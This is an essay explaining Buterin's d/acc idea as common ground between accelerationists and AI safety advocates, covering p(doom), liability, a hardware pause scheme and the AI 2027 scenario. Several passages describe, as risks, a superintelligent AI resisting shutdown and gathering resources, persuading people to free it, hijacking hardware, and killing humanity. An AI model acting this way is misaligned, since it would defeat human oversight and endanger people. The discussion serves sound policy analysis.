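# Vitalik Buterin's case that accelerationists and AI safety advocates share core values

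## Who were the two camps, and what did Buterin propose?

Vitalik Buterin's *My techno-optimism*, published on 27 November 2023, is an essay of about 10,000 words on which technologies people should speed up and which they should treat with care. Buterin is a programmer who co-founded Ethereum, the second most valuable blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers keep in step, with no company in charge). The essay appeared during a dispute over artificial intelligence. Effective accelerationists, or e/acc, wanted technological progress, including AI, to go as fast as possible. AI safety advocates thought advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and wanted research, rules or delay to prevent one. Buterin proposed a philosophy of technology, called d/acc, that he thought people in both camps could hold.

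### The accelerationists

E/acc began on Twitter. An account named Beff Jezos announced the movement in May 2022 to applause, criticism and bafflement, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. Guillaume Verdon, whom Fortune (2023) describes as a former Google quantum computing engineer, ran the account. Buterin uses the pseudonym in his essay because Forbes did not identify Verdon until December 2023.

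Verdon and a co-author who signed as bayeslord set out the doctrine that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). They start from physics, arguing that matter that captures and uses up energy faster is more likely to persist and spread, so the universe favors things that copy themselves, and later things that think. Companies and states compete for resources in the same way, which in their view makes capitalism a form of intelligence too. They argue that planners cannot steer such a system because they see only part of it and model even that part crudely. Worse, planners make everyone do the same thing. The two cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to how much fitness varies within it. Heavy regulation, they argue, reduces that variety and so slows civilization down. They add in passing that e/acc has no particular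 loyalty to biological life.

Even if the physics is right, a description of what tends to happen doesn't settle what anyone should want. A commenter under the notes imagined a doctor who leaves a cancer untreated because the patient's body will nourish younger living things. Buterin did not discuss the thermodynamics. He took e/acc to mean appreciating technology's enormous benefits and wanting them sooner, which is far easier to agree with.

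Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who co-founded the firm Andreessen Horowitz, brought a similar message to a much larger audience. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argued that growth comes only from more people, more natural resources and better technology. Because populations are leveling off and resources are limited, only technology can keep growth going. He argued that markets should direct it, because buyers and sellers know what people need and that knowledge never reaches a central planner. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that inventors keep only about 2 percent of the value they create, with the rest going to everyone else.

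Andreessen went further on AI. He argued that because AI could cure diseases and prevent car crashes, slowing it down would cause preventable deaths, which he called "a form of murder". The charge holds only if AI saves more people than it kills, which was the point in dispute. He put "existential risk", the safety advocates' term for threats to humanity's survival, first in a list of slogans for what he called a campaign against technology and life. He said his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people. Beff Jezos's Twitter handle comes first in the list of "patron saints" at the end of the manifesto.

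### The AI safety camp

The name e/acc is a play on EA, or effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Many effective altruists concluded that few things could do more good than preventing human extinction, and that AI was one of its likelier causes. They funded and staffed much of the early work on AI safety. Not everyone who worried about AI was an effective altruist. Elon Musk, the most famous of the worriers in 2023, came to the subject as a technology executive. Accelerationists seldom made this distinction and called everyone concerned a "doomer".

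The worriers fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. A superintelligent machine could pursue almost any goal better with more resources, and could not pursue it at all once someone switched it off. It would therefore have reason to gather resources and protect itself, even though nobody built greed or fear into it. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. In his account of the argument, Buterin notes that the Earth holds many resources and that humans are a predictable threat to such a machine's safety. Instructing it to love and protect people does not solve the problem, because nobody knows how to write that instruction so that it still works in situations its makers did not foresee. A superintelligence that turned against humans might leave no survivors, even on Mars, whereas a pandemic or a nuclear war would probably leave some.

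Estimates of the probability that AI kills everyone, known in the field as p(doom), vary enormously. Buterin cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put it at 5 to 10 percent on average, roughly a person's odds of dying from injuries and other non-biological causes. He tells readers to be wary of speculative stories with many steps and admits that AI extinction is one, but he takes it seriously because it has survived more than a decade of scrutiny. That is a fair reason to worry "at least a little bit", as he puts it, though in 2023 the scrutiny was still mostly argument because no superintelligence existed to study.

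### The OpenAI dispute

Until the autumn of 2023, the two camps mostly fought online. On 17 November, the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board belonged to a nonprofit that governed the business, and its duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity. OpenAI (2023) announced only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out in *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* that two of the four remaining directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism.

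People had been given little explanation, so they supplied their own. Andreessen posted "E/acc!" the next day, according to Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, and Beff Jezos wrote that effective altruists had always planned to infiltrate and subvert. The Economist ran *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (2023) under a line about "doomers and boomers" fighting for dominance. The Free Press described a contest between effective altruists and e/acc over the soul of Silicon Valley. Good Morning America reported that nearly all of OpenAI's 800 or so employees signed a letter telling the board to resign. Altman got his job back four days after his dismissal.

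Later evidence does not fit the ideological reading well. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published, the firm concluded that the board had acted because trust between Altman and the directors had broken down, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. A committee of OpenAI's new board commissioned the review, so it is not disinterested, but sworn testimony from the other side supports its conclusion. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Toner, in testimony at the May 2026 trial of a lawsuit brought by Musk, described a pattern in Altman's behavior related to his honesty and resistance to oversight. Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who had helped remove Altman, confirmed writing a memo that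 accused him of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman told the court that he was honest and trustworthy.

Safety was still a concern, though. McCauley testified, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), that doubts about the nonprofit board's control were growing just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Directors who expect to supervise something dangerous have more reason than most to care whether the chief executive tells them the truth. The firing made the camps' dispute public, but it was a poor test of either camp's ideas about AI.

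Buterin had seen OpenAI's structure as a well-meant check on profit, but he judged it "an abject failure" in practice because an unaccountable handful of people (he counted five, though the company's notice lists four) had made a momentous decision on secret information and refused to explain it. He saw the same flaw in many other plans to save the world, which give a small group enormous, opaque power in the hope that things turn out well. He offered d/acc as an alternative to such plans.

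### Why both camps might listen to him

Buterin had credibility with both camps. He had created Ethereum at 19, and he shared the accelerationists' impatience with regulators. He thought American drug approval was far too slow and that delays to vaccines had caused deaths. He also took the extinction argument seriously and set it out at length. Roberts (2023), in *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*, read the essay as a reply to Andreessen that endorsed much of the manifesto, and praised Buterin for showing no contempt toward people who disagreed with him.

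Buterin thanks people from both sides for feedback on the essay. Nate Soares belongs to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was warning about superintelligence long before the term was widely known, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded a lot of AI safety research. Sriram Krishnan was then an investor at Andreessen's firm, and Eli Dourado is an economist who writes about speeding up growth. Giving feedback did not commit any of the four to Buterin's argument. Dourado did, however, join Buterin on Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024), at an Ethereum conference that devoted a full day to the idea. In March 2026, Verdon debated Buterin in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, a podcast from the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm.

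### What d/acc means

The "acc" stands for acceleration, as in e/acc, and the "d" stands for defense, decentralization, democracy and differential. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) later combined all four as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". In the original essay, he advises readers to think of defense first because the other meanings follow from it.

Buterin distinguishes technologies that make it easier to attack people from those that make it easier to fend off attacks, sometimes without help from a large central authority. By attack he means anything that harms people's interests enough for them to feel they must respond. When defense is easy, fewer people die and less gets destroyed. Buterin cares at least as much about how easy defense affects the way people govern themselves.

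His example is Switzerland, where cantons hold much of the power, referendums settle major questions, and people often cannot name their president. Buterin credits clever politics for part of this loosely governed country's survival and the mountains for much of the rest. The hill peoples of Zomia, in the Southeast Asian highlands, also stayed beyond the reach of states largely because of the terrain. On the flat Eurasian steppe, where horsemen meet no natural barriers, he finds the exact opposite of good government. In a 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, he said that islanders can safely value trade and openness, while people on the Mongolian steppe learn to "conquer or be conquered".

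This historical argument is weak. Afghanistan is also mountainous but is not liberal, and natural barriers can protect despots too. The examples support a more limited claim, that a free and loosely governed society is more likely to last where defense is easy. That is enough for Buterin's purpose, because people can choose to build technologies that make defense easier, even though they cannot change their geography.

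Buterin has another reason for thinking that defense helps freedom, drawn from an experiment that went wrong. Gitcoin, a funding program in the Ethereum world, topped up small donations to public projects using a formula that favored projects with many donors. Some of the money went to Twitter influencers whom part of the community considered harmful. Buterin proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, and lots of people hated the idea. He concluded that groups can reward good things together fairly easily but are bad at punishing bad things together. Mob justice is the standard example, and this weakness is why even democratic organizations tend to leave punishment to a small board. Technology that blocks threats reduces the need for such boards. A secure internet gives governments less cause to invade people's privacy in pursuit of hackers, and fast vaccines remove much of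 the case for going after people who spread a disease.

### Four fields of defense

Buterin divides defensive technology first into atoms and bits, and then divides each again.

For large physical threats, Buterin thinks sturdy infrastructure deserves more attention than missile shields, since most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than blast or radiation. He cites Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected after Russia's invasion. For microscopic threats, he points to research on far-ultraviolet light, which can kill airborne germs in occupied rooms. Balvi, a fund that grew out of an accidental cryptocurrency windfall in 2021, has paid for some of that work.

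In the world of bits, Buterin distinguishes two kinds of defense by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. He calls it cyber defense when they can agree easily. One example is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. A person could use one to show a website that she holds a valid passport from some country without disclosing who she is, which would help the site keep out fake accounts. He uses the term info defense for cases where people disagree about who is in the wrong, as they do over misinformation. Here he admires Community Notes, the Twitter system that attaches corrections to posts. It picks notes that users across the political spectrum approve, which may not be the most popular ones. Buterin concedes that he is stretching the word "defense" here, since such tools mostly help well-meaning people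 agree.

Buterin does not claim the underlying idea as his own. Effective altruists already called it differential technology development, which means advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones, and he cites a 2022 exposition by Oxford researchers. human.tech's *What is d/acc* traces the idea further back, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The older idea concerns the order in which technologies arrive, and Buterin adds a concern with who controls them. He would object to a single world laboratory that perfected safe AI before anyone else could build the dangerous kind, even though it would get the order right.

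Buterin acknowledges that his classification is imprecise. Nuclear weapons favor attack while nuclear power favors neither side, and a technology's role may change from one decade to the next. After going through the four fields, he also points out a larger gap. Better air filters, safer wallets and honest fact-checking would make the world more secure, he writes, but they do not yet deal with "the big elephant in the room", superintelligent AI.

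## How does Buterin argue that the two camps have common ground?

Buterin begins the 2023 essay with points that accelerationists already accept and works toward points that safety advocates already accept. Near the top he puts three versions of an internet meme. In the usual version, a boy stands at a fork in the road, with one branch leading to a bright castle and the other to a dark, stormy one. Buterin explained his changes in his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. The accelerationist picture has one road, which leads to the bright castle, and a bear chasing the boy, so he is safe only if he hurries. The anti-technology picture has no bear. The bright castle is beside the boy or behind him, and the only way forward leads to the dark one. Buterin's own picture has both the bear and the fork, so the boy has to keep moving and pick the right branch.

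None of Buterin's pictures specifically represents AI safety advocates. He associated the anti-technology picture with degrowth, the idea that rich economies should stop expanding. But Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, said safety advocates usually argue that technology is good in general and that AI may be an exception. By that description, they belong with Buterin in the third picture. Accelerationists are harder to place there, because the fork in that picture matters only if somebody can steer, and Verdon and bayeslord had argued that nobody can steer a civilization well.

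### What delay costs and what effort buys

Buterin's main evidence for the benefits of technology is a chart of life expectancy over the past century. The two world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward all appear as dips, but the gains from food, sanitation, medicine and infrastructure are far larger than any of them. He concludes that even a decade of delay does enormous harm. He also objects to the results of past arguments against growth. The fear that a growing population would use up the Earth's resources helped inspire China's one-child policy and forced sterilizations in India, and that fear has repeatedly proved wrong. He writes that any proposal to slow technology down makes him uneasy, and that he departs from open enthusiasm "with a heavy heart".

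An accelerationist could agree with all of that. But the chart is weaker evidence about AI than about medicine, because human extinction would leave nobody to draw such a chart. It shows how well people recovered from disasters that left survivors.

Buterin first disagrees with the accelerationists over pollution. London's air, deadly in the Great Smog of 1952 and even dirtier in the late 19th century, has since become far cleaner. When he visited China in 2014, researchers thought the smog was taking more than five years off people's lives, but by 2020 the air often seemed as clean as in many Western cities. He concludes that one generation of technology often causes a problem and the next one fixes it, but only if people set out to fix it. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels became good because decades of worry about the climate led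 engineers to work on them and governments and companies to fund the research. He denies that an unstoppable "techno-capital machine", a favorite accelerationist phrase for markets and invention driving each other, did any of this by itself.

The two examples show different kinds of progress. Solar power involved building something better, which accelerationists like. Protecting the ozone layer required a treaty that phased out chemicals companies were making at a profit. Anyone who accepts both as models of progress accepts that progress sometimes includes restrictions, which is a bigger concession than Buterin's friendly tone suggests.

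### AI as a new kind of mind

Buterin argues that AI is a new type of mind that may overtake the human one, so he sees few precedents for it: the origin of life, multicellular organisms surpassing single cells, humans surpassing monkeys, and perhaps the Industrial Revolution. He says people who dismiss worries about AI tend to compare it instead to the wheel, the printing press, contraception and social media. Those inventions upset the societies they entered and many people opposed them, but on balance the pessimists were wrong. In the interview he asked whether AI is the next big tool or the alternative to man. He admitted that it had been a tool so far, but said it kept passing the tests people had proposed as the mark of a human mind, and he expected the list of things it could not do to keep shrinking.

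On this point, the dispute does seem to be about forecasts. An accelerationist and a safety advocate can share all the hopes raised by the life expectancy chart and still disagree about which series AI belongs to, which depends on what AI will turn out to do. Counting precedents can't settle the question, because the short series has only four or five members. That is enough to justify caution but too few to estimate the odds.

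Buterin adds two fears that don't depend on extinction. People might survive as the pets of machines that make every important decision, or live under a government that uses AI to watch everyone and can never be removed.

As he heard it, the safety movement told AI developers to stop, while e/acc told them they were already heroes, and he saw why the second message was more popular. With d/acc, he would tell them to build, and to make money at it, but to choose more carefully what they built. His examples range from image editors in which an artist and an AI take turns improving a picture to brain-computer interfaces, which connect a person's brain directly to a machine. In the interview he suggested that people who had joined e/acc because they wanted humanity to become superintelligent should work on these interfaces.

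### Something for everyone

Toward the end of the essay, Buterin lists eight existing philosophies and tells the followers of each why d/acc should suit them. For accelerationists, it is "a subspecies of e/acc", but more selective and intentional. For effective altruists, it is a re-branding of differential technology development, "with a greater emphasis on liberal and democratic values". For libertarians, it is a more pragmatic version of their philosophy that accepts some government intervention now to prevent a much worse loss of freedom later. The list also covers public health advocates, blockchain advocates, Pluralists (who want better technology for democratic cooperation), solarpunks (who favor collective action) and lunarpunks (who prize privacy).

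Buterin never says that the two camps have the same values and different forecasts, but readers often interpret the essay this way, and several parts of it support them. He praises technology in terms both camps would accept, bases his case for caution largely on what kind of thing AI is, and includes both camps by name in a list of those he welcomes. The list is weaker support than it looks, because two philosophies can each be compatible with Buterin's and still conflict with each other. Two of the entries also contain mild criticisms of people's values or priorities. He thinks effective altruists should put more weight on liberal and democratic values, and accelerationists should care more about which technologies they speed up.

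Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, came closer to what Buterin wrote. Two days after the essay appeared, he described it as a synthesis of ideas that people often think are in tension, rather than a simple call to stop, slow down or go faster. Buterin has kept to that position. In a 2026 post on X that HODL FM quoted, he contrasted "choosing a positive direction" with "undifferentiated acceleration of the arrow".

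### How likely is doom, and which doom is worse?

On the day he published the essay, Buterin wrote on Twitter that his p(doom) was around 0.1, or 10 percent. In 2024 he told 80,000 Hours that it had fallen to 9 or perhaps 8 percent. He felt that AI had improved less between March 2023 and March 2024 than in the year before, and he suspected that companies had made a one-time leap by spending vastly more on training. He was also pleased that the risk was no longer an obscure interest of nerds. He considered whether safety worries had made engineers more careful, but was not convinced. In August 2025, in a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, he put his p(doom) at 12 percent.

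Wiblin, whose own estimate was about 10 percent, called this almost the most inconvenient number a person could have. Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 will think the benefits of AI far outweigh it and want to go faster, while someone who puts it at 1 in 2 will think going faster is crazy. Wiblin thought it was really unclear what to do between 1 and 10 percent. Buterin compared it to COVID, which he considered a terrible political problem because the disease was only moderately severe. He said nobody would have cared if it had been no worse than flu, and everyone would have agreed to close everything immediately if it had killed 45 percent of those infected.

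Wiblin's contrast states the "different forecasts" idea more clearly than anything Buterin says, but it relies heavily on people's estimates of the odds of doom. Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), cautioned that nobody has a scientific way to determine those odds, and that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilization. A person who counts a permanent tyranny as doom will report a higher figure than one who doesn't, even if both expect the same future. The figures therefore partly reflect people's judgments about which outcomes are bad enough to count.

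Buterin told Wiblin that he thought his essay was well received partly because it took seriously the prospect of AI creating a totalitarian world government, which many people feared most. Wiblin said that he worried most about AI escaping human control, but that AI-enabled tyranny was not far behind. He suggested that perhaps everybody feared both and disagreed only about which to rank first. If so, they had much more in common than they realized and might fight less. Buterin said he absolutely agreed.

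The idea is hopeful, but a ranking of fears reflects both forecasts and values. People may rank tyranny first because they think it is more likely than extinction, or because they think it is nearly as bad.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose extinction would be a loss of 100 units, and delaying AI would be a loss of 2 because cures and growth would arrive later. Suppose too that delay halves the risk of extinction. If *p* is p(doom), going ahead has an expected loss of 100*p*, and delaying has an expected loss of 50*p* + 2. Delay is better when 50*p* is more than 2, that is, when p(doom) is above 4 percent.

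In this example, delay would also require a central authority, with a 5 percent chance that it ends in lock-in, a tyranny nobody can undo. One person thinks lock-in is as bad as extinction and gives it a cost of 100, which adds 5 to the expected cost of delay and raises the threshold to 14 percent. Another thinks lock-in is bad but leaves people alive with something to hope for, and gives it a cost of 20, which adds only 1 and puts the threshold at 6 percent. Both put p(doom) at 9 percent, so the first opposes delay and the second supports it.

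| Choice | Expected cost at a p(doom) of 9% | Delay pays above |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 9 | – |
| Delay, no risk of lock-in | 6.5 | 4% |
| Delay, lock-in costs 100 | 11.5 | 14% |
| Delay, lock-in costs 20 | 7.5 | 6% |

The first person goes ahead and the second delays, and only their values explain the difference because they agree about every probability. Different forecasts can also lead to different choices, since the first person would delay too if her p(doom) were 20 percent. The 5 percent is also a forecast, of the extra risk of lock-in that delay brings. Buterin fears that AI will help tyrants even if nobody slows it down. If going ahead carried the same 5 percent risk of lock-in, the two risks would cancel and the threshold would drop back to 4 percent for both people.

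The arithmetic also shows how the two people could agree without changing their values. If the chance of lock-in falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, the first person's threshold falls from 14 percent to 6 percent, and both people choose delay. Wiblin similarly argued that a policy that reduced the danger from AI without centralizing power might win far broader support. He thought it would be hard to find one, but Buterin had a proposal within a year.

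### Liability and the pause button

In *d/acc: one year later*, published in January 2025, Buterin wrote that the best criticism of his first essay had come from the AI safety community. They argued that better vaccines and safer software are fine if the world has fifty years to prepare. But if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, somebody also has to slow down the dangerous work, which requires laws that powerful people will dislike. Buterin admitted that the first essay had offered little on this beyond vague appeals not to build risky kinds of superintelligence. In the new essay, he asked what regulation he would support if the risk were high and superintelligence possibly five years away.

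Buterin had two worries about regulation. California's failed bill SB-1047 would have required safety testing for models that cost more than $100 million to train. He disagreed with critics who called it a threat to open source, but he thought it was too closely tailored to the technology of the time. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just trained an excellent model for a reported $6 million, well below the bill's threshold. He also worried about militaries, which he considered the most likely culprits in an AI catastrophe and which governments normally exempt from safety rules.

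His first choice was therefore legal liability, which makes people pay for harm they cause whatever technology they used. He would start with users, because they decide what an AI does. If users were liable for the results, they would want AI that does what they ask, and companies would build what he calls "mecha suits for the human mind" instead of independent artificial beings. (A mecha is a giant robot controlled by a person inside.) One objection is that many users could never pay for a catastrophe. Buterin replied that the average customer of an AI company has money to lose and would demand safer products, but he partly accepted the objection and was willing to extend liability to deployers, who offer AI as a service, and to developers, who build it. He also suggested holding the owners of computers or other equipment liable if an AI hijacked it and did catastrophic harm, which would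 give them a reason to secure it beforehand.

Liability can appeal to libertarians, and Buterin notes that economists who lean that way often support it. But it works badly for the largest harms, because no company could pay damages for human extinction. Buterin concedes that it would not restrain armies either.

If liability weren't enough, Buterin would add a "soft pause" button that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years in an emergency. He thought that a year of work at wartime intensity could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. One way to create the button would be to put a secure chip in every piece of industrial-scale AI hardware. The hardware would keep running only if it received three digital signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would be the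 same for all machines, so the bodies could not keep some running while shutting down others.

Several features address fears of a central authority. The scheme would exclude consumer laptops, and the nuisance of fetching a signature every week would discourage anyone from extending it to them. Developers would lose very little until an emergency came. Inspectors could check hardware at random, and armies would find it difficult to get the kind of exemption they might get from a pause that relied on law alone. Buterin also expected hardware controls to stay useful longer than rules about training costs, because AI has depended on computing power through several generations of technology. Cutting available computing power by a factor of ten to a hundred might decide whether people could stop a runaway AI.

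Each of the three bodies could still stop the world's AI by refusing to sign. That is a great deal of central power, which Buterin wanted to reduce. But a body that abused its veto would also shut down its own side's machines. Buterin was trying to lower the 5 percent in the illustration. He preferred this approach to the plan of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wanted the United States to race ahead and then force limits on China. Buterin wrote that if limits were needed, they should be the same for everyone.

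He did not expect either measure to last. He thought a laptop would probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. A pause would give people time to build defenses, which was still the main plan.

### The reply to AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo (another former OpenAI researcher), the blogger Scott Alexander and several colleagues released AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which companies build superhuman AI by 2027. In one of its two endings, the United States races China, and in 2030 an AI called Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Buterin responded in July with *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He expected slower progress but accepted the scenario's dates for the sake of argument. He objected that the leading AI acquires almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve, in a world that has supposedly cured cancer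 and even aging by 2029.

Buterin proposed a defense against each part of the attack. Better indoor air might cut the spread of a disease by a factor of 4, instant testing by 3 and stronger immune defenses by 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18, which he thought would stop even measles. Software developers could use very capable AI to find the holes in their code before releasing it. Personal AIs, loyal to their owners, could help people resist a machine's persuasion. These defenses would not guarantee humans an easy victory, but an AI that expected its attack to fail even partly might not attack. The plan depends on local authorities keeping control of their own security, on Consensus-1 being unable to hack all of them at once, and on people still wanting to defend themselves.

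Buterin drew some conclusions from this that safety advocates would welcome, and others that many would not. He still favored slowing superintelligence, preferring that it come in ten years rather than three, and in thirty rather than ten. He thought a treaty on the most advanced hardware was probably the least intrusive way to slow it. He also supported work on making AI behave well and forcing AI companies to be more open about what they did. But he thought it risky to oppose open AI models on principle, or to help one well-meaning company or country win the race. If the winner's AI then went wrong, nobody would have the means to resist it.

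Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, shared the worry about relying on a single dominant AI, agreed about open models, and accepted that slower progress would leave more room for defense, but he did not believe the defenses would arrive in time. In the scenario's bad ending, nobody has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there are no loyal personal AIs to distribute. He also feared that defenders six months behind would lose. Tom Davidson, another commenter, thought six months might not matter much, since an AI would need years to build factories and robots.

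That spring Kokotajlo had put his p(doom) at 70 to 80 percent, roughly six times the figure Buterin gave in August. Yet both men wanted international rules for the most advanced AI, and neither wanted one company or country to use it to rule. They disagreed about how far ahead the leader in AI would get and whether its rivals would have any AI they could trust. Because these are disagreements about forecasts, the exchange fits the popular reading of Buterin rather well, but only for one of the two camps, since an accelerationist who puts p(doom) near zero would see no reason to sign the treaty.

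## Which disagreements does he treat as conflicts of values?

Some of Buterin's disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on p(doom). They concern who should hold power, what place humans should have alongside smarter machines, whose weapons deserve praise, and whether technology will develop in a good direction if left to markets. He has these disagreements even with people who fear AI or love technology as much as he does. He doesn't separate the factual disagreements from the value disagreements, and most involve both facts and values.

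### Who may hold the power

Many people who fear superintelligence want one body to build it, or to stop everyone else from building it. Buterin mentions a proposal for a multinational consortium to develop advanced AI, which he says would naturally turn into a minimal world government if it succeeded. Others hope for a "pivotal act", in which an AI performs a single task that leaves the world safer and then shuts itself down. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he gave the example of an AI that develops all the defenses d/acc calls for and burns every chip farm to gain a couple more decades.

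His objection to giving a few people "extreme and opaque power" is old, but he thinks AI makes it more urgent. In the past, even a despot could not be everywhere or watch everyone, so he had to rely on local agents, which left people some freedom, as in the Chinese proverb "The sky is high and the emperor is far away." Modern transport removed much of the distance, and AI may remove the limits on how many people a ruler can watch. In the interview, Buterin described how the Russian authorities let a protest go ahead, use cameras and facial recognition to identify who came, and knock on their doors days or months later. He fears that the tools that let OpenAI serve over 100 million customers with 500 employees will let 500 people, or even five, rule a country.

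In November 2023 he tested how widely people share this fear. He asked them to choose between letting one group monopolize highly advanced AI with a ten-year head start and delaying it by ten years for everyone. He ran separate polls on three platforms for a corporation, a government and a multinational body as the monopolist. A majority chose delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them.

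Buterin conceded that each poll was small but thought their uniform results made up for it. They do so only in part, because the voters were mostly his own followers, who are probably warier of central control than other people, and many may have voted in several of the polls. The polls also left out the option accelerationists want, which is to go ahead with no monopoly and no delay. Still, the same option won whichever monopolist a poll named, so the voters were not simply objecting to companies or to governments.

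He drew two lessons from the result that are in tension. One was that people may have become too willing to accept delay because they forget how much good technology does. The other was that safety advocates had chosen an unpopular remedy. He argued that people resist licensing schemes that confine AI to a few developers because they don't want anyone to monopolize something so powerful. He wondered whether an outright ban on the most advanced research, perhaps with an exception for medicine, might be more popular, especially if the law required developers to publish the models it still allowed.

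In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggested that distrust of authority was driving the whole public argument. He thought that some people on X who appeared to be disputing technical claims about whether AI would turn on its makers feared Big Brother most, and hated any proposal to put computing power under central control. Others found centralization worrying but possibly the lesser evil, and Wiblin leaned this way himself. He attributed his own trust in authority to growing up in Australia in the 1990s and 2000s with a fairly benevolent government, a nice school and nice parents, to which Buterin replied that he was "from Mother Russia".

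Buterin also argued that distrust of authority extends beyond American libertarians. Governments distrust one another, and many countries restrict American technology partly because they fear American spying. Many people might accept their own government as ruler of the world, but far fewer would accept a major government picked at random, which could be the American, Russian or Chinese one.

Wiblin answered that hardly any safety advocates ever wanted a central authority, and that they came to the idea reluctantly because they thought a world without one would be unstable. Buterin found this hard to dismiss because he had doubts about the main alternative, polytheistic AI. Its supporters want every country, company and person to have AIs, so that none can dominate. Buterin agreed that any political theory based on human history would support this over "the big centralised god", but he was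 not sure the balance could last.

His reasoning depends on how AI improves. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the leader keeps the same proportional lead. If growth speeds up as an AI becomes more capable, the lead widens. Suppose an AI's percentage growth rate is proportional to its capability, and one AI starts 10 percent ahead of another. By the time the second is ten times as capable as it was at the start, the first is eleven times as capable as the second. A sudden breakthrough could be worse, because whoever found it first could use it to find the next ones before anyone else.

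Buterin opposes a single world project mainly because he would not trust whoever ran it, while his doubts about polytheistic AI come from a prediction about how evenly AIs will advance. Someone who shared his distrust but expected AIs to advance at similar speeds could embrace polytheistic AI without reservation.

### Whether people stay in charge

Buterin would be unhappy even with a stable balance among superintelligent AIs, because he thinks humans would become pets. When he asked people which fictional future with superintelligent AI they would want to live in, by far the most common answer was the Culture, the setting of a series of novels by Iain Banks. People in the Culture live for around 400 years in comfort and good health, but machines called Minds make the important decisions, and the humans in the stories mostly run errands for them.

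Buterin does not believe that the arrangement in *Star Trek*, where humans still give the orders, could last. A superintelligent machine would know more and think better than the person commanding it, so a civilization that let its machines decide would outperform one that insisted on human control. The machines might also persuade humans to free them. He asks readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old and trying to persuade the child to sign a paper setting them free. This comparison assumes that the machine wants freedom, which safety researchers hope to prevent. The argument about competition doesn't depend on that assumption and is harder to answer.

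His solution is for humans to become superintelligent themselves. People would begin with software that keeps a person involved at every step. Brain-computer interfaces would then let people and computers exchange information in milliseconds instead of seconds. Biological improvements to the brain might follow, and eventually people might upload their minds to computers. He admits that the later stages "get weird". He also worries about devices that can read and write thoughts, so he wants a security-minded open-source movement to lead the work.

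Wiblin called merging humans with AI a false hope, for two reasons. He thought dangerous AI might arrive within five or ten years, well before the necessary interfaces were ready. He also doubted that a merged mind could compete. An engineer who wanted the fastest flight from New York to London would not build a machine around a bird, because the bird would slow it down. He likewise expected companies and countries to drop the human part of a human-AI hybrid as soon as a pure AI worked better. Keeping humans involved would therefore require a ban on pure AI, which he thought would be very hard to achieve.

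Buterin replied that, unlike intelligence, flight is easy to specify. Much success comes from playing political games, and the economist Robin Hanson has argued that human intelligence evolved largely for that purpose. Engineers also already model AI on humans, in a sense, because they train it on enormous amounts of human text and video.

That answers only part of the objection. Human writing may be essential for training an AI even if living humans add nothing once the training is over. Buterin more or less conceded the long-run problem. He mentioned Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which uploaded minds multiply until competition leaves no room for leisure, and wondered whether such competition might eventually eliminate consciousness. He said that if he lived in that world, his first instinct might be to board a spacecraft and leave at 99 percent of the speed of light.

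Wiblin's objections concern what is possible. Gavin Leech, a critic of the Culture whom Buterin quotes, partly makes a different objection, about what people should want. He agrees that humans in the novels have little real work to do, but thinks only a few people have so strong a need to be needed that they would give up the Culture's comforts. For everyone else, being a pet might be a good life. Buterin cannot refute that with a forecast, because he and Leech could expect the same future and still disagree about whether to welcome it. Some accelerationists have a further reason not to share Buterin's concern, since Verdon and bayeslord had said they felt no special loyalty to biological life.

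### Military technology and trust in America

Buterin is "particularly ambivalent" about the accelerationists' enthusiasm for military technology. In 2023 he could easily see the good in the United States making weapons that Ukraine used to defend itself. But he argues that to praise military technology in general, a person has to believe that the dominant technological power will be on the right side of most conflicts, now and in the future. He asks whether being e/acc means being "an America maximalist", who bets everything on the government's morals and the country's success.

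Accelerationists can answer that they are making a smaller bet. If America's rivals will build advanced weapons anyway, supporting American ones requires only the belief that America is more likely than its rivals to use them well. A country that doesn't build such weapons has to rely on its rivals' restraint. This is a good reply for the weapons of the next few years, but it is weaker over longer periods because future governments will inherit the arsenal, and nobody knows who will run them.

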